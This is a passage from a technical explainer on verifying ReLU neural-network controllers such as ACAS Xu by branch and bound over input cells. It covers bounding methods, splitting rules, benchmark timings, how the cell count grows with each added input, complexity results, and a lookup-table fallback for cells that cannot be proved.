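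In a deeper network the verifier works backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs. It replaces each output by one of its two lines, taking the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative, because it wants a lower bound on the margin. It then writes each unit's input as a weighted sum of the layer before and repeats the replacement until only the network's inputs remain. The outcome is

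$$m(x) \ge a_1 x_1 + \dots + a_n x_n + c \quad \text{for all } x \text{ in the cell}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at a corner of the cell, where each input takes its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and its upper limit if it is negative. If that smallest value is at least zero, the verifier has proved the cell. Li and colleagues note that one such pass takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training. The lines depend on each unit's range $[l, u]$, and running the same procedure on every hidden unit in turn gives the tightest ranges.

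### Why a smaller cell gives tighter bounds

All the error in the linear bounds comes from undecided units. For such a unit the upper line is highest above the ReLU at $z = 0$, where the gap is

$$\frac{u\,|l|}{u+|l|} \;\le\; \frac{u+|l|}{4}$$

Narrowing the unit's range therefore reduces the worst possible gap in proportion. A cut can also shift the range entirely to one side of zero, which removes the gap. In the example, both units have a gap of $\tfrac{2}{3}$ on the full domain. After a cut at 0.5, $q$ is always off in the left half and $p$ is always on in the right half. Each half has one undecided unit left, with a gap of $\tfrac{1}{3}$. Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* that once every unit in a cell is decided, the network is a single linear function there and the linear bounds are exact.

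Splitting a cell works well only if the verifier recomputes every unit's range after each cut. Bunel and colleagues shrank boxes step by step around the point where the margin is smallest and compared two ways of bounding the margin. Keeping the old bounding lines and changing only the input limits gave much looser bounds than rebuilding all the lines, and the difference was larger for a deep ACAS Xu network than for a shallow network.

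Interval bounds also improve on smaller cells, but more slowly. On $[1.25, 2]$ both units are on and $f$ is exactly 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of $2 - 0.25 = 1.75$. For any cell of width $w$ to the right of 1, the upper bound is $1 + w$. The verifier needs cells no wider than 0.5 there to prove $f \le 1.5$ and no wider than 0.1 to prove $f \le 1.1$. It cannot prove the true bound $f \le 1$ with cells of any positive width.

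### The branch-and-bound loop

Bunel and colleagues showed that several verifiers which looked unrelated, Reluplex among them, are all versions of one search procedure from optimisation, called branch and bound. For cells it looks like this:

```
waiting = [the whole domain]
proved  = [ ]
while waiting is not empty:
    take a cell C out of waiting
    compute a guaranteed lower bound on the margin over C
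    if the bound is 0 or more:
        add C to proved                          (accept)
    else:
        run the network on one or more points of C
        if the margin is negative at a point:
            stop and report that point           (refute)
        else:
            cut C in two along one input
            add both halves to waiting           (split)
report that the property holds; proved is the cover
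```

With interval bounds, the loop proves the worked example in seven steps, always cutting at the midpoint.

| Step | Cell | Upper bound on $f$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 2] | 2 − 0 = 2 | cut at 0.5 |
| 2 | [−1, 0.5] | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | accept |
| 3 | [0.5, 2] | 2 − 0 = 2 | cut at 1.25 |
| 4 | [0.5, 1.25] | 1.25 − 0 = 1.25 | accept |
| 5 | [1.25, 2] | 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 | cut at 1.625 |
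| 6 | [1.25, 1.625] | 1.625 − 0.25 = 1.375 | accept |
| 7 | [1.625, 2] | 2 − 0.625 = 1.375 | accept |

The cover has four cells. Linear bounds with a well-chosen slope need one, at a higher cost per cell.

When `waiting` is empty, the accepted cells cover the whole domain, because the cells in the two lists together cover it at every step. At the start, `waiting` holds the domain itself. Accepting a cell moves it from one list to the other, and cutting a cell replaces it with two halves that fill the same space, including the face they share. The order of the cells and the position of the cuts affect only the running time. The argument does require sound bounds, and the program must use the same number for the cut in both halves. If the program runs out of time, `waiting` lists the cells that are still unproved.

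If the limit in the example is changed to 0.9, the loop refutes the property. The bound on $[-1, 2]$ fails, and the midpoint, 0.5, gives an acceptable value of 0.5, so the program cuts there. It accepts the left half. On the right half it tries the midpoint, 1.25, finds $f = 1$, which exceeds the limit, and stops. Real verifiers search more thoroughly for violations. Li and colleagues describe starting α,β-CROWN with a search that follows the network's gradient from many points towards a violation before cutting anything, then searching again within the cells. The program also runs the network on each candidate. This check is useful because a general-purpose optimiser in the comparison by Bunel and colleagues returned several false counterexamples.

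### Which input to cut

The loop doesn't specify which input to cut, and this choice has a large effect on the number of cells. The simplest rule is to cut the cell's longest side, which makes sense only if the inputs are on a common scale. In raw units, starting from the whole ACAS Xu domain, this rule would halve the distance range 14 times before it cut either angle.

ReluVal (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) also considers the network's slope. For each input $k$, it computes an upper limit $U_k$ on how steeply any score can change with that input anywhere in the cell. It then splits the cell along the input with the largest $U_k \times (\text{side length})$. Rubies-Royo and colleagues object that $U_k$ can be far above any slope that occurs in the cell, and that a steep slope that does occur may be confined to a tiny part of it.

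Their alternative aims at the source of the error, the undecided units. They compute each unit's range by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints. The solver also returns what economists call shadow prices, which measure how fast the answer would change if a constraint moved. The sides of the cell are constraints too, so these rates let the verifier estimate every unit's new range $[l, u]$ after a cut along each input, without making the cut. It then picks the input that minimises

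$$L = \sum_{\text{units}} \max(0, u)\cdot\max(0, -l)$$

where a decided unit contributes zero. The table compares the two rules on the ten ACAS Xu rules. Both versions used the same linear-programming bounds and ran without parallelism on an Intel i7-5820K, with a three-hour limit per network.

| ACAS Xu rule | Networks | Boxes with the slope rule | Boxes with bound rates | Time relative to the slope rule |
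|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 5,241 | 4,541 | 0.87 |
| 2 (networks both solved) | 30 | 799 | 553 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 42 | 464 | 164 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 42 | 84 | 82 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1 | 491 | 369 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 1 | over 1,808, timeout | 1,210 | under 0.68 |
| 7 | 1 | timeout | timeout | – |
| 8 | 1 | 95 | 245 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 947 | 737 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1 | 105 | 63 | 0.77 |

The counts include boxes that the verifier later cut. Each cut adds one cell to the final cover and two boxes to the count, so the 737 boxes for rule 9 correspond to 369 proved cells. Bound rates reduced both the number of boxes and the time on eight of the ten rules, usually by a modest amount. Both versions timed out on rule 7. Bound rates did worse on rule 8, where the task was to find a counterexample and the order of the search matters more.

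Bunel and colleagues try cutting the box along each input, compute a quick rough bound on both halves, and keep the cut that improves the bound most. Compared with cutting the longest side, this reduced the number of boxes about tenfold on a subset of 20 ACAS Xu problems.

Li and colleagues usually prefer a rule that needs almost no extra computation, because it reuses the linear bound from the previous step. It cuts the input with the largest $|a_k| \times (\text{side length})$, where $a_k$ is that input's coefficient in the bound. For example, if the bound is $3x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and the sides have lengths 1 and 10, the products are 3 and 1, so the verifier cuts $x_1$. The longest-side rule would cut $x_2$. Unlike $U_k$, $a_k$ comes from the bound that the verifier is trying to raise. Li and colleagues say that their preferred rule does not always beat the longest-side rule.

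Tighter bounds reduce the number of cells far more than a better cutting rule does. In a 2026 experiment, described below, ReluVal needed 621,592 cells to prove rule 1 on one network. Rubies-Royo and colleagues used the same kind of slope rule with linear-programming bounds and needed about 2,600 cells for all 45 networks together. However, these tighter bounds take longer to compute for each cell. Bunel and colleagues' implementation, which also solves linear programs, took about 1.8 seconds per cell on average. α,β-CROWN uses the faster backward pass and bounds tens of thousands of cells at once on a graphics processor. At that speed, it makes sense to use a moderately good cutting rule that needs no extra computation.

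### Splitting hidden units instead of inputs

A verifier can also split on a hidden unit, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases so that the unit needs no approximation in either. In the worked example, splitting on $q$ means cutting at $x = 1$, where the unit switches on. For $x \le 1$, $q$ is zero and the upper line for $p$ gives at most 1. For $x \ge 1$, $f = x - (x-1) = 1$. These two cases prove even $f \le 1$, which interval bounds cannot prove with any number of cuts.

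With two inputs the difference is clearer. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, use the small network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$, which computes the larger of $x$ and $y$ when both lie between 0 and 1. The property is that the output never exceeds 1. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(y-x)$ switches on along the diagonal $x = y$, and every box that touches the corner $(1, 1)$ has points on both sides of it. After $n$ cuts of $x$ towards that corner, with $y$ between $a$ and 1, the linear upper bound is still

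$$1 + \frac{1}{(1-a)\,2^n + 1}$$

The excess roughly halves with each cut but never reaches zero, so bisection along $x$ does not finish. This is partly because the property has no slack, and bisection would finish if the limit were slightly above 1. The example still shows that axis-parallel cuts are inefficient when the network switches along a diagonal.

Hjort and Rezine's program, DCut, therefore cuts diagonally. It picks an undecided unit and uses the linear bounds on that unit's input as the cutting surfaces. This produces up to three pieces, one where the unit is certainly on, one where it is certainly off, and one in between. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, DCut needed fewer pieces than ReluVal in 93.53% of the cases. The count fell from 621,592 to 17,532 for rule 1, and from 33,000 to 64 in one case for rule 3. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of the cases, because it solves linear programs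 to fit each new piece. Its pieces are also not boxes aligned with the inputs, which makes the finished cover harder to store and search.

Bunel and colleagues compared splitting inputs with splitting units on ACAS Xu and found little difference when both versions recomputed their bounds after each split. Input splitting had an advantage because its pieces remain boxes, and their quick method for choosing a cut works on boxes. That advantage is specific to small controllers. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 hidden units, and cutting one input narrows the ranges of many units at once. With hundreds of inputs, one cut changes very little, and splitting units works better.

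Verifiers that split on units must also choose which unit to split. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a program to make this choice. The program first learned from decisions made by existing hand-written rules, then improved by trial, with a penalty for choices that led to large searches. Swisa and Katz built it into Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and tested it on the first four ACAS Xu rules across all 45 networks. The first three splits in every run followed an existing hand-written splitting rule.

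| Rule for choosing the unit | Solved | Timed out after 1 hour | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 23 | 693 s |
| Polarity (range most evenly balanced around zero) | 143 | 27 | 771 s |
| BaBSR (largest estimated gain in the bound) | 145 | 25 | 776 s |
| Pseudo-impact (largest effect in earlier splits) | 107 | 63 | 1,347 s |

The learned rule beats the others, but each benchmark needed its own agent and about two hours of training. Even with this rule, splitting units is still at a disadvantage on these networks, as the times below show.

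### When a cell goes to an exact solver

Cutting works badly on a cell where the property holds by a hair, since the bounds must become almost perfect before the verifier can accept it. For such a cell it can be quicker to solve the problem exactly. Bunel and colleagues give the standard encoding, a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided unit, with input $z$ in $[l, u]$ and output $y$, gets a variable $\delta$ that is 0 or 1:

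$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,\delta, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-\delta)$$

If $\delta = 0$, the constraints force $y = 0$, and if $\delta = 1$, they force $y = z$. The solver then searches for an input in the cell with a negative margin. Only undecided units need a variable $\delta$, so a cell with $k$ undecided units has at most $2^k$ cases. With ten undecided units, that is at most 1,024 linear programs, but with 200 the bound is too large to be useful. It is therefore better to split the cell first and call the exact solver only when few undecided units remain.

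ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, works this way on rule 9. It cuts the rule's box into 6,300 regions, bounds each one, and passes the hard ones to a mixed-integer solver. In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (2020), Bak, Tran and colleagues report that this took 318 seconds when they tested it on a laptop. They note that ERAN's developers chose the number 6,300 by hand, and that no measurement includes the time the developers spent finding it.

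Bak and colleagues' own verifier, nnenum, is exact from the start. It pushes the whole cell through the network as one set and splits the set whenever a unit could be either on or off, so each final piece has a single on/off pattern. Rule 9 has 338,600 such patterns, which nnenum checked in 88 seconds. An older program, NNV, took 12,576 seconds to explore the same number. Most of the speedup came from solving fewer linear programs. nnenum keeps a rough outer approximation of each set alongside the exact one, and solves a linear program only when the approximation is too loose to show whether a unit is on or off.

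An exact search takes the same time whether a property holds by a wide or narrow margin, whereas coarse bounds are fastest when the margin is wide. Rule 1 has a wide margin because it allows clear-of-conflict scores up to 1,500, far above any the networks produce. Neurify, which bounds and splits, was clearly the fastest on that rule. On rules 2 to 4, nnenum was generally faster on problems that took longer than about two seconds. A verifier for a whole domain should therefore use bounds first, then an exact solver on the cells the bounds fail to prove. Some cells may still be unproved at the smallest size anyone is willing to check, and these need separate treatment.

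### How fast the ACAS Xu rules became

Bak and colleagues ran several verifiers on one laptop with a six-core Intel Xeon E-2176M. The table lists the verifiers' times for rules 5 to 10 beside the Reluplex times from 2017, which come from a different machine.

| Rule | Reluplex (2017) | Marabou | Neurify | nnenum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.4 h | 33 min | 12 s | 13 s | holds |
| 6 | 50 h | 8.4 h | 4 s | 143 s | holds |
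| 7 | timeout | no result | 804 s | 5,948 s | fails |
| 8 | 11 h | no result | 64 s | 0.7 s | fails |
| 9 | 28 h | 4.2 h | 393 s | 88 s | holds |
| 10 | 5.5 h | 47 min | 1 s | 12 s | holds |

For the four rules that hold, nnenum was more than 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex had been. Its 12 threads can account for a factor of at most about 12, and a newer processor for perhaps a few times more. The rest comes from better methods. Bunel and colleagues had already compared methods on the same hardware, giving each one core of an Intel i7-5930K. Reluplex solved 79% of 188 ACAS Xu problems within two hours, and Bunel and colleagues' best input-splitting method solved 98% within one hour.

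nnenum solved all 180 problems, the first four rules on each of the 45 networks, in under ten minutes each. Ten minutes on six cores is one core-hour, about the same computing time that Swisa and Katz gave Marabou in 2025, when it failed on 23 of 170 problems even with the learned rule. Hjort and Rezine report that DCut, on a 16-core AMD Threadripper, finished more than 90% of its ACAS Xu cases in under 10 seconds and took 146 seconds on the slowest, although ReluVal was usually faster.

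Most of the ten rules are now easy to check, but rule 7, which bans strong turns over the entire operating domain, took much longer to settle. Reluplex ran out of time on it, as did the later input-splitting programs of Rubies-Royo and colleagues. Neurify and nnenum each found a counterexample in 2020, nnenum after checking hundreds of millions of on/off patterns. So this network sometimes advises a strong turn when none should be necessary. One counterexample shows that no complete cover for rule 7 exists, but not how much of the domain is affected. To find that out, the verifier has to continue after the first counterexample, setting the failing cells aside and proving the others.

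## How does the number of cells grow with each added input?

Every added input multiplies the number of cells. Suppose a verifier cuts input $i$, which has range $R_i$, into slices of width $w_i$. Every slice of one input meets every slice of the others, so a grid over $d$ inputs has

$$N = \frac{R_1}{w_1}\times\frac{R_2}{w_2}\times\dots\times\frac{R_d}{w_d}$$

cells. With 64 slices per input, which is what six rounds of halving produce, three inputs need 262,144 cells, five need about 1.07 billion and twenty need about $10^{36}$. A computer that proved a billion cells per second would finish the five-input grid in about a second and would need some $4\times10^{19}$ years for the twenty-input one.

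The number of slices can differ from input to input. For one ACAS Xu network, slices of 500 feet, one degree and 100 feet per second give $122 \times 360 \times 360 \times 11 \times 12$, or about 2.1 billion cells. All 45 networks together need about 94 billion.

### How the safety margin sets the cell width

The verifier can use wide cells where the property holds comfortably. Suppose the margin is at least $m$ everywhere, and the bound on a cell of width $w$ is off by at most $Lw$. The verifier then accepts every cell no wider than $m/L$. If all inputs share a common range $R$, the count is at most

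$$N \le \left(\frac{R\,L}{m}\right)^{d}$$

rounded up to whole slices. The earlier example $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ has one input with range 3, and its interval bounds are off by at most the cell width, so $L = 1$. Proving $f \le 1.5$ leaves a margin of 0.5 and needs at most 6 equal cells, and proving $f \le 1.1$ needs at most 30. With no margin, the formula gives no finite number.

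Because the number of inputs is the exponent in the cell count, halving the margin doubles the count for one input, but multiplies it by 8 for three inputs and by 32 for five.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, prove a bound of this kind for a verifier that always halves a box's longest side. They use it to check Lyapunov functions, which are quantities that must keep falling as a controlled system settles towards its target. In the worst case the number of boxes is of the order of

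$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}\;K\,c}{2\delta}\right)^{d} \times V$$

where $K$ limits how steeply the checked function can change, $\delta$ is the required accuracy, $V$ is the volume of the domain, and $c$ is the ratio of its longest side to its shortest, or 2 if that is larger. The $\sqrt{d}$ appears because a cube's corners lie further from its centre as the number of inputs grows. On its own it contributes a factor of about 5 for three inputs and 56 for five.

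Wei and colleagues need fewer boxes because they also use the function's slope at the centre of each box and a limit on its curvature. The error of the bound then shrinks with the square of the box's width, so halving the margin multiplies the number of boxes for five inputs by about 6 instead of 32. The method needs smooth networks, which excludes ReLU networks because their curvature has no limit at the creases.

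### Small cells gather along a surface

A uniform grid uses the narrowest slices everywhere, whereas the branch-and-bound loop makes small cells only where the margin is small. For a property that compares two advisories, the margin is small near the decision boundary. It grows roughly in proportion to the distance from the boundary, so a cell twice as far away can be about twice as wide.

The boundary is the set of solutions to one equation in the $d$ inputs, so it has $d-1$ dimensions. It is a curve with two inputs and a surface with three. In a grid with 64 slices per input, the boundary passes through about $64^{d-1}$ cells.

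The verifier also needs larger cells to fill the rest of the domain, but these only about double the total. Halving every side of a cell produces $2^d$ pieces. A flat surface crosses about half of them, and the other half need no further splitting. The last column gives the total over six rounds of halving.

| Inputs | Uniform grid | Smallest cells along the surface | Whole adaptive cover |
|---|---|---|---|
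| 3 | 262,144 | 4,096 | 9,556 |
| 5 | 1.07 billion | 16.8 million | 34.7 million |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 2.1 × 10³⁴ | 4.2 × 10³⁴ |

These counts are order-of-magnitude estimates, since a tilted or folded surface crosses more cells and a network with five advisories has several boundaries. The growth is still exponential because each added input multiplies the count by 64. Adaptive splitting removes only one factor of 64, so it allows about one more input than a uniform grid for the same number of cells. Faster programs help little more, since even a thousandfold speedup allows fewer than two extra inputs at 64 slices each.

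### Counts from collision avoidance systems

A French team compared ACAS Xu networks with the lookup table, using the table's grid lines as cell edges. With all five inputs, there are 36.784 million cells. Fixing two of them, the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, reduces the count to 304,000. The team writes the larger count as "36,784.10^6" with a decimal comma, which is easy to misread as 36.8 billion.

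The ratio between the two counts is exactly 121, or 11 × 11. The product formula gives this ratio if the table has 12 values for each speed, and so 11 intervals between them. The smaller count assumes that the aircraft have already lost vertical separation ($\tau = 0$). Because the two speeds account for the whole ratio, the larger count seems to assume this too. The team ran its proofs only on the smaller set, which took two to three days. At the same pace, the five-input set would take eight to ten months.

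Julian and Kochenderfer give cell counts for two systems, each with three inputs. They chose the cells for a study of how encounters develop over time, which needs narrow cells to keep the predicted positions accurate.

| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| How the cells arise | 380 altitudes × 43 vertical speeds × 40 times | 360 headings × about 206,000 positions |
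| Average slices per input | 87 | 420 |
| Networks × advisories to check | 9 × 9 | 40 × 5 |
| Queries to the verifier | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Processor time | 5.54 hours | 227 hours |

HorizontalCAS has 113 times as many cells as VerticalCAS with the same number of inputs, so the width of the slices can matter as much as the dimension. Turns probably explain part of the difference, because they change position and heading together, which makes the next position harder to bound. HorizontalCAS needed 282 times as many queries but took only 41 times as long. Small cells are quick to prove, and the average HorizontalCAS query took about 55 microseconds.

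Wider cells take longer to verify. When Julian and Kochenderfer enlarged each HorizontalCAS cell by 5% of the distance to the intruder to allow for sensor error, the verifier needed about 100 times as long.

These figures give a rough estimate of the computation needed to add both speeds to HorizontalCAS. The work would grow to about 27,500 processor-hours, or 11 days on 100 processor cores, with 11 slices per speed, as in the French count, and to 40 million processor-hours with 420 slices per speed. The lower estimate is probably too low for a study of motion, because a speed slice 100 feet per second wide adds 100 feet of uncertainty to the predicted position every second.

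### Reducing the count, and what each method gives up

The most effective reduction is already part of the ACAS Xu design. Describing two aircraft in a horizontal plane takes eight numbers: two coordinates, a heading and a speed for each. The networks instead use the intruder's position and heading relative to the ownship, along with both speeds, which leaves five. At 64 slices per input, removing three inputs gives a uniform grid 262,144 times fewer cells. The proof loses no generality, provided the right advisory does not depend on where the encounter happens or which way is north.

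Mirror symmetry saves much less. Reflecting an encounter changes the sign of both angles and swaps left and right, so half the cells could stand for the other half if the network used after a weak left turn mirrored the one used after a weak right turn. Training does not guarantee this, and a proof for one side covers the other only if the two sides match exactly. Engineers can force a match by running the network on one side only and reflecting its answer for the other. This halves the number of cells, regardless of the number of inputs.

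Fixing an input removes a factor from the product, but it also removes nearly all of the original domain from the proof. The French team argues from the table that its two speeds are usually the worst case, because slower aircraft get similar advisories, but its proofs do not cover other speeds. Julian and Kochenderfer's method failed in early tests when they gave both aircraft the same speed, so a result for 200 and 185 feet per second does not automatically hold at other speeds. Dropping the intruder's vertical speed from VerticalCAS removes an input with 39 values in the table, but Teuber and colleagues found that a proof for level flight does not carry over to climbing or descending intruders.

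Training a separate network for each value of an input loses no generality if the input is discrete, as the previous advisory is. The verifier then repeats its work for each of the five advisories instead of dividing another input dimension. Time is continuous, so using a separate network for each value of $\tau$ requires rounding. HorizontalCAS rounds down to one of eight values, so the network for 40 seconds also handles 59 seconds. The proof covers this as long as the system in the aircraft rounds the same way.

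Wide cells far from danger keep the whole domain covered, but they give weaker conclusions because each may contain more possible advisories. Julian and Kochenderfer made the VerticalCAS cells smallest near equal altitude. They also cut off the edges of the domain. Their cells extend to 3,000 feet of altitude difference and 2,500 feet per minute of vertical speed, while the networks accept 8,000 and 6,000, so the cells cover about 16% of the networks' input volume. The analysis still includes an intruder that enters from above or below, but not an ownship that climbs faster than 2,500 feet per minute.

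### Hardness results in the input dimension

An exact method like nnenum's, which lists the network's linear pieces and checks each one, might avoid the exponential growth that comes from cutting the input domain into boxes.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give a bound on the number of pieces. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on along a flat cut through the input space, and $n$ such cuts divide a $d$-dimensional space into at most

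$$1 + n + \binom{n}{2} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$$

pieces. For the two-unit example with one input, this gives three pieces: below 0, between 0 and 1, and above 1. Within each piece, the inputs to the next layer are again linear, so that layer can divide each piece in the same way. A network with $h$ hidden layers of $n$ units therefore has at most on the order of $n^{hd}$ pieces.

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six layers of 50 units. The first layer can divide the input domain into up to 2,369,936 pieces, and all six layers together can divide it into up to about $2\times10^{38}$. Trained networks have far fewer. If pieces were as dense across the whole domain as in the small box of rule 9, which has 338,600 on/off patterns, the domain would hold about $10^{13}$ pieces.

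When $d$ and $h$ are fixed, $n^{hd}$ is a polynomial in the width of the network, which is the formal sense in which having few inputs helps. But for a network with the shape of ACAS Xu's, the exponent is 30, so doubling the width would multiply the bound by about a billion. A running time such as $2^d \times n^2$, where the number of inputs affects only a separate factor, would be much better. Froese and colleagues show that, under assumptions that most computer scientists accept, no method achieves a running time of this form for all networks.

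Their proof turns a graph problem into a verification problem. Each node of a graph has one of $k$ colours, and the task is to choose one node of each colour so that an edge joins every two chosen nodes. Froese and colleagues build a network with one hidden layer and $k$ inputs, each representing the choice of a node of one colour. They number the nodes so that no two pairs have the same sum, so the sum of two inputs identifies the edge between them. The largest possible output is $k + k(k-1)/2$ if the graph problem has a solution, and at least 1 lower if it does not. With five colours, deciding whether the output ever exceeds 14 therefore solves the graph problem.

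The conclusion about running time depends on the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. If the hypothesis is true, the exponent of $n$ has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, so listing all the pieces is essentially the best method in the worst case. Froese and colleagues also prove that the problem stays hard even with a single input when the number of layers is unlimited.

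*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that when the number of inputs can grow without bound, checking whether a network's output stays below a limit is coNP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. So a method that was fast on every such network would also quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

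These theorems concern the hardest possible networks, such as those that encode graph puzzles, and a trained controller may be much easier. They rule out a method that avoids exponential growth for every network, but they still allow large improvements in speed. *Hyperlyve* (2026) presents a parallel program that lists the linear pieces of deep ReLU networks over 150 times as fast as competing tools, and uses it to prove stability for systems that other verifiers cannot handle. If each new input multiplies the work by 64, that speedup allows slightly more than one extra input in the same running time.

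### How many inputs recent proofs have reached

Recent proofs that cover a whole box of states by input splitting reach about six inputs. Wei and colleagues test their method on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, as do Li and colleagues. The usual model of this vehicle has six state variables: two positions, the tilt angle and the rate of change of each.

A rough calculation shows why progress slows at about this point. If a graphics processor bounds 200,000 cells per second, and the small cells lie along a surface with 64 slices per input, then six inputs take about an hour and a half, seven take four days, eight take more than eight months, and ten take nearly 3,000 years.

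Engineers can shift this limit by training the network to be easy to verify, which was not done for the ACAS Xu networks. Li and colleagues describe a training method that divides the domain into boxes, computes a guaranteed bound on each one, and adjusts the network to improve the bounds that fail. This raises the ratio of the margin to the bounding error, and with six inputs, doubling that ratio reduces the number of cells 64-fold. For the planar quadrotor, the method produced a network that took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples alone.

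Methods that follow a system forward from a limited set of starting states avoid covering the whole domain, but they also struggle with more variables. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tested six tools on 12 benchmark problems with 2 to 12 state variables. The paper's own tool certified the required behaviour in problems with up to six variables. No tool solved the 12-variable quadrotor problem, although two computed the reachable states of a 12-variable aircraft model that turned out to violate its specification. Every tool also failed on a spacecraft docking problem with four variables, so dimension is not the only obstacle.

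Other methods handle fewer dimensions or do not prove safety. In a ten-minute test in *SCORE* (2026), methods that combined neural networks with general-purpose logic solvers handled at most two dimensions. A statistical method handled 500 in the same time, but it estimates safety from sampled states rather than proving it for every state.

Networks that take images as input have far too many inputs for any of these methods. With a trillion cells, a verifier could halve the range of 40 pixels once each. In a small image of 784 pixels, the other 744 would keep their full range, so the bounds would hardly improve. Researchers often assume that real images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, but nobody has an exact description of that surface that a program could divide into cells.

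Text also has too many possible inputs to check every one. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about $10^{47}$ possible inputs of only ten fragments, and real inputs are much longer. For networks that read images or text, verifiers therefore prove only local stability around individual chosen inputs.

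## What is done with cells that cannot be proved?

A cell stays unresolved because the verifier's bounds are too loose, a decision boundary runs through the cell, or the property fails somewhere inside it. Splitting the cell into smaller ones fixes loose bounds and can isolate a violation, but it never removes a decision boundary.

### Why a boundary cell never has a single advisory

Suppose a network has one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and chooses whichever of two advisories has the lower score. Clear of conflict scores $x$ and weak left scores $\tfrac{2}{3} - x$, so clear of conflict wins below $x = \tfrac{1}{3}$ and weak left wins above it. A verifier tries to prove that each cell has only one possible advisory. It cuts at ½ and proves the right half, then cuts the left half at ¼ and proves the piece below ¼. Every midpoint is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so no cut lands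 on ⅓ and one cell always has the boundary in its interior. After 20 cuts that cell is about a millionth wide, but even perfect bounds could not prove that it has only one possible advisory, because the network still gives both there.

With several inputs, halving the sides of the cells along the boundary halves the volume they occupy but never brings it to zero.

If weak left scores $1 - x$ instead, the two scores meet at ½, where the first cut falls. Clear of conflict is then best throughout the left half, except at the edge, where the two tie. If the property requires a strictly lower score, both halves fail, and so does every smaller cell that touches ½. If the property allows ties, both halves pass. Allowing ties is sound only if the software in the aircraft breaks them in favour of the permitted advisory. Otherwise, the safe convention is to count a tie as a failure.

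A point on a face shared by two cells causes no difficulty, because both cells' lists of possible advisories include the one the network gives there.

Whether a boundary between two advisories matters depends on the property. If the property bans strong turns, a boundary between clear of conflict and weak left doesn't matter, but one between clear of conflict and strong left borders a region that violates the property. The safe-region property of Julian and colleagues also holds in a cell that contains a boundary if both advisories are safeable throughout the cell.

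Running the network at a few points in the cell often shows why the proof failed. Two points with different advisories show that a boundary crosses the cell, and a single point that breaks the rule is a violation. If all the points give the same advisory and none breaks the rule, either the bounds are too loose or the samples missed a small violation. Determining which requires tighter bounds or an exact solver.

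### Cutting to a minimum size, then solving exactly

An exact solver eventually settles every cell, but a few cells take far longer than the rest. Irfan, Julian and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, measured this on 45 networks for ACAS sXu, a relative of ACAS Xu for small drones. They trained the networks, each with five hidden layers of 30 units, on an early prototype of the sXu table. They grouped neighbouring table points with the same advisory into boxes and used the verifier Marabou to check whether the network gives that advisory everywhere in each box. Marabou searches for an input where another advisory scores as low or lower, so a tie counts as a failure. When a box failed, the program cut it into four and tried again, until each side spanned 5% of that input's range.

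Irfan and colleagues ran this on 36,375 boxes, about 1% of the total. The median solving time was 3 seconds.

| Boxes | Threads | Time limit or time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 36,277 | 4 | 20 minutes |
| 95 | 8 | 2 hours |
| 3 | 96 | finished within 45 minutes |

Each of the last three boxes may have used up to 72 thread-hours, compared with 12 thread-seconds for the median box. A program that gives every cell the same generous time limit would reserve most of its time for cells that never need it, so it makes sense to raise the limit in stages.

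For a boundary cell, the solver returns an input where the network selects the other advisory. This result is definite, but it does not determine what the aircraft should do in that cell.

### Answering failed cells from the lookup table

One solution is to stop using the network there. Damour, Pagetti and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combine the neural networks with a small extract of the lookup table, which they call a safety net. They are the French team whose cell counts appeared earlier. Their controller does the following once a second:

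```
find the box that contains the current state
if the box is on the list of failed boxes:
    answer from the stored extract of the lookup table
else:
    answer from the neural network
```

The team draws up the list before flight. The boxes are the cells of the table's own grid, so each has a table entry at every corner. For a box $l$, the property is

$$\text{decisions}_{NN}(l) \subseteq \text{decisions}_{LUT}(l)$$

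The left side is the set of advisories the network can give anywhere in the box, and the right side is the set the table gives at the corners. If the table gives weak left at every corner, the network must give weak left throughout the box. If the table gives weak left at some corners and clear of conflict at others, the network may give either one anywhere in the box. A decision boundary between two advisories can therefore run through a box without making it fail, provided the table gives both advisories at the corners.

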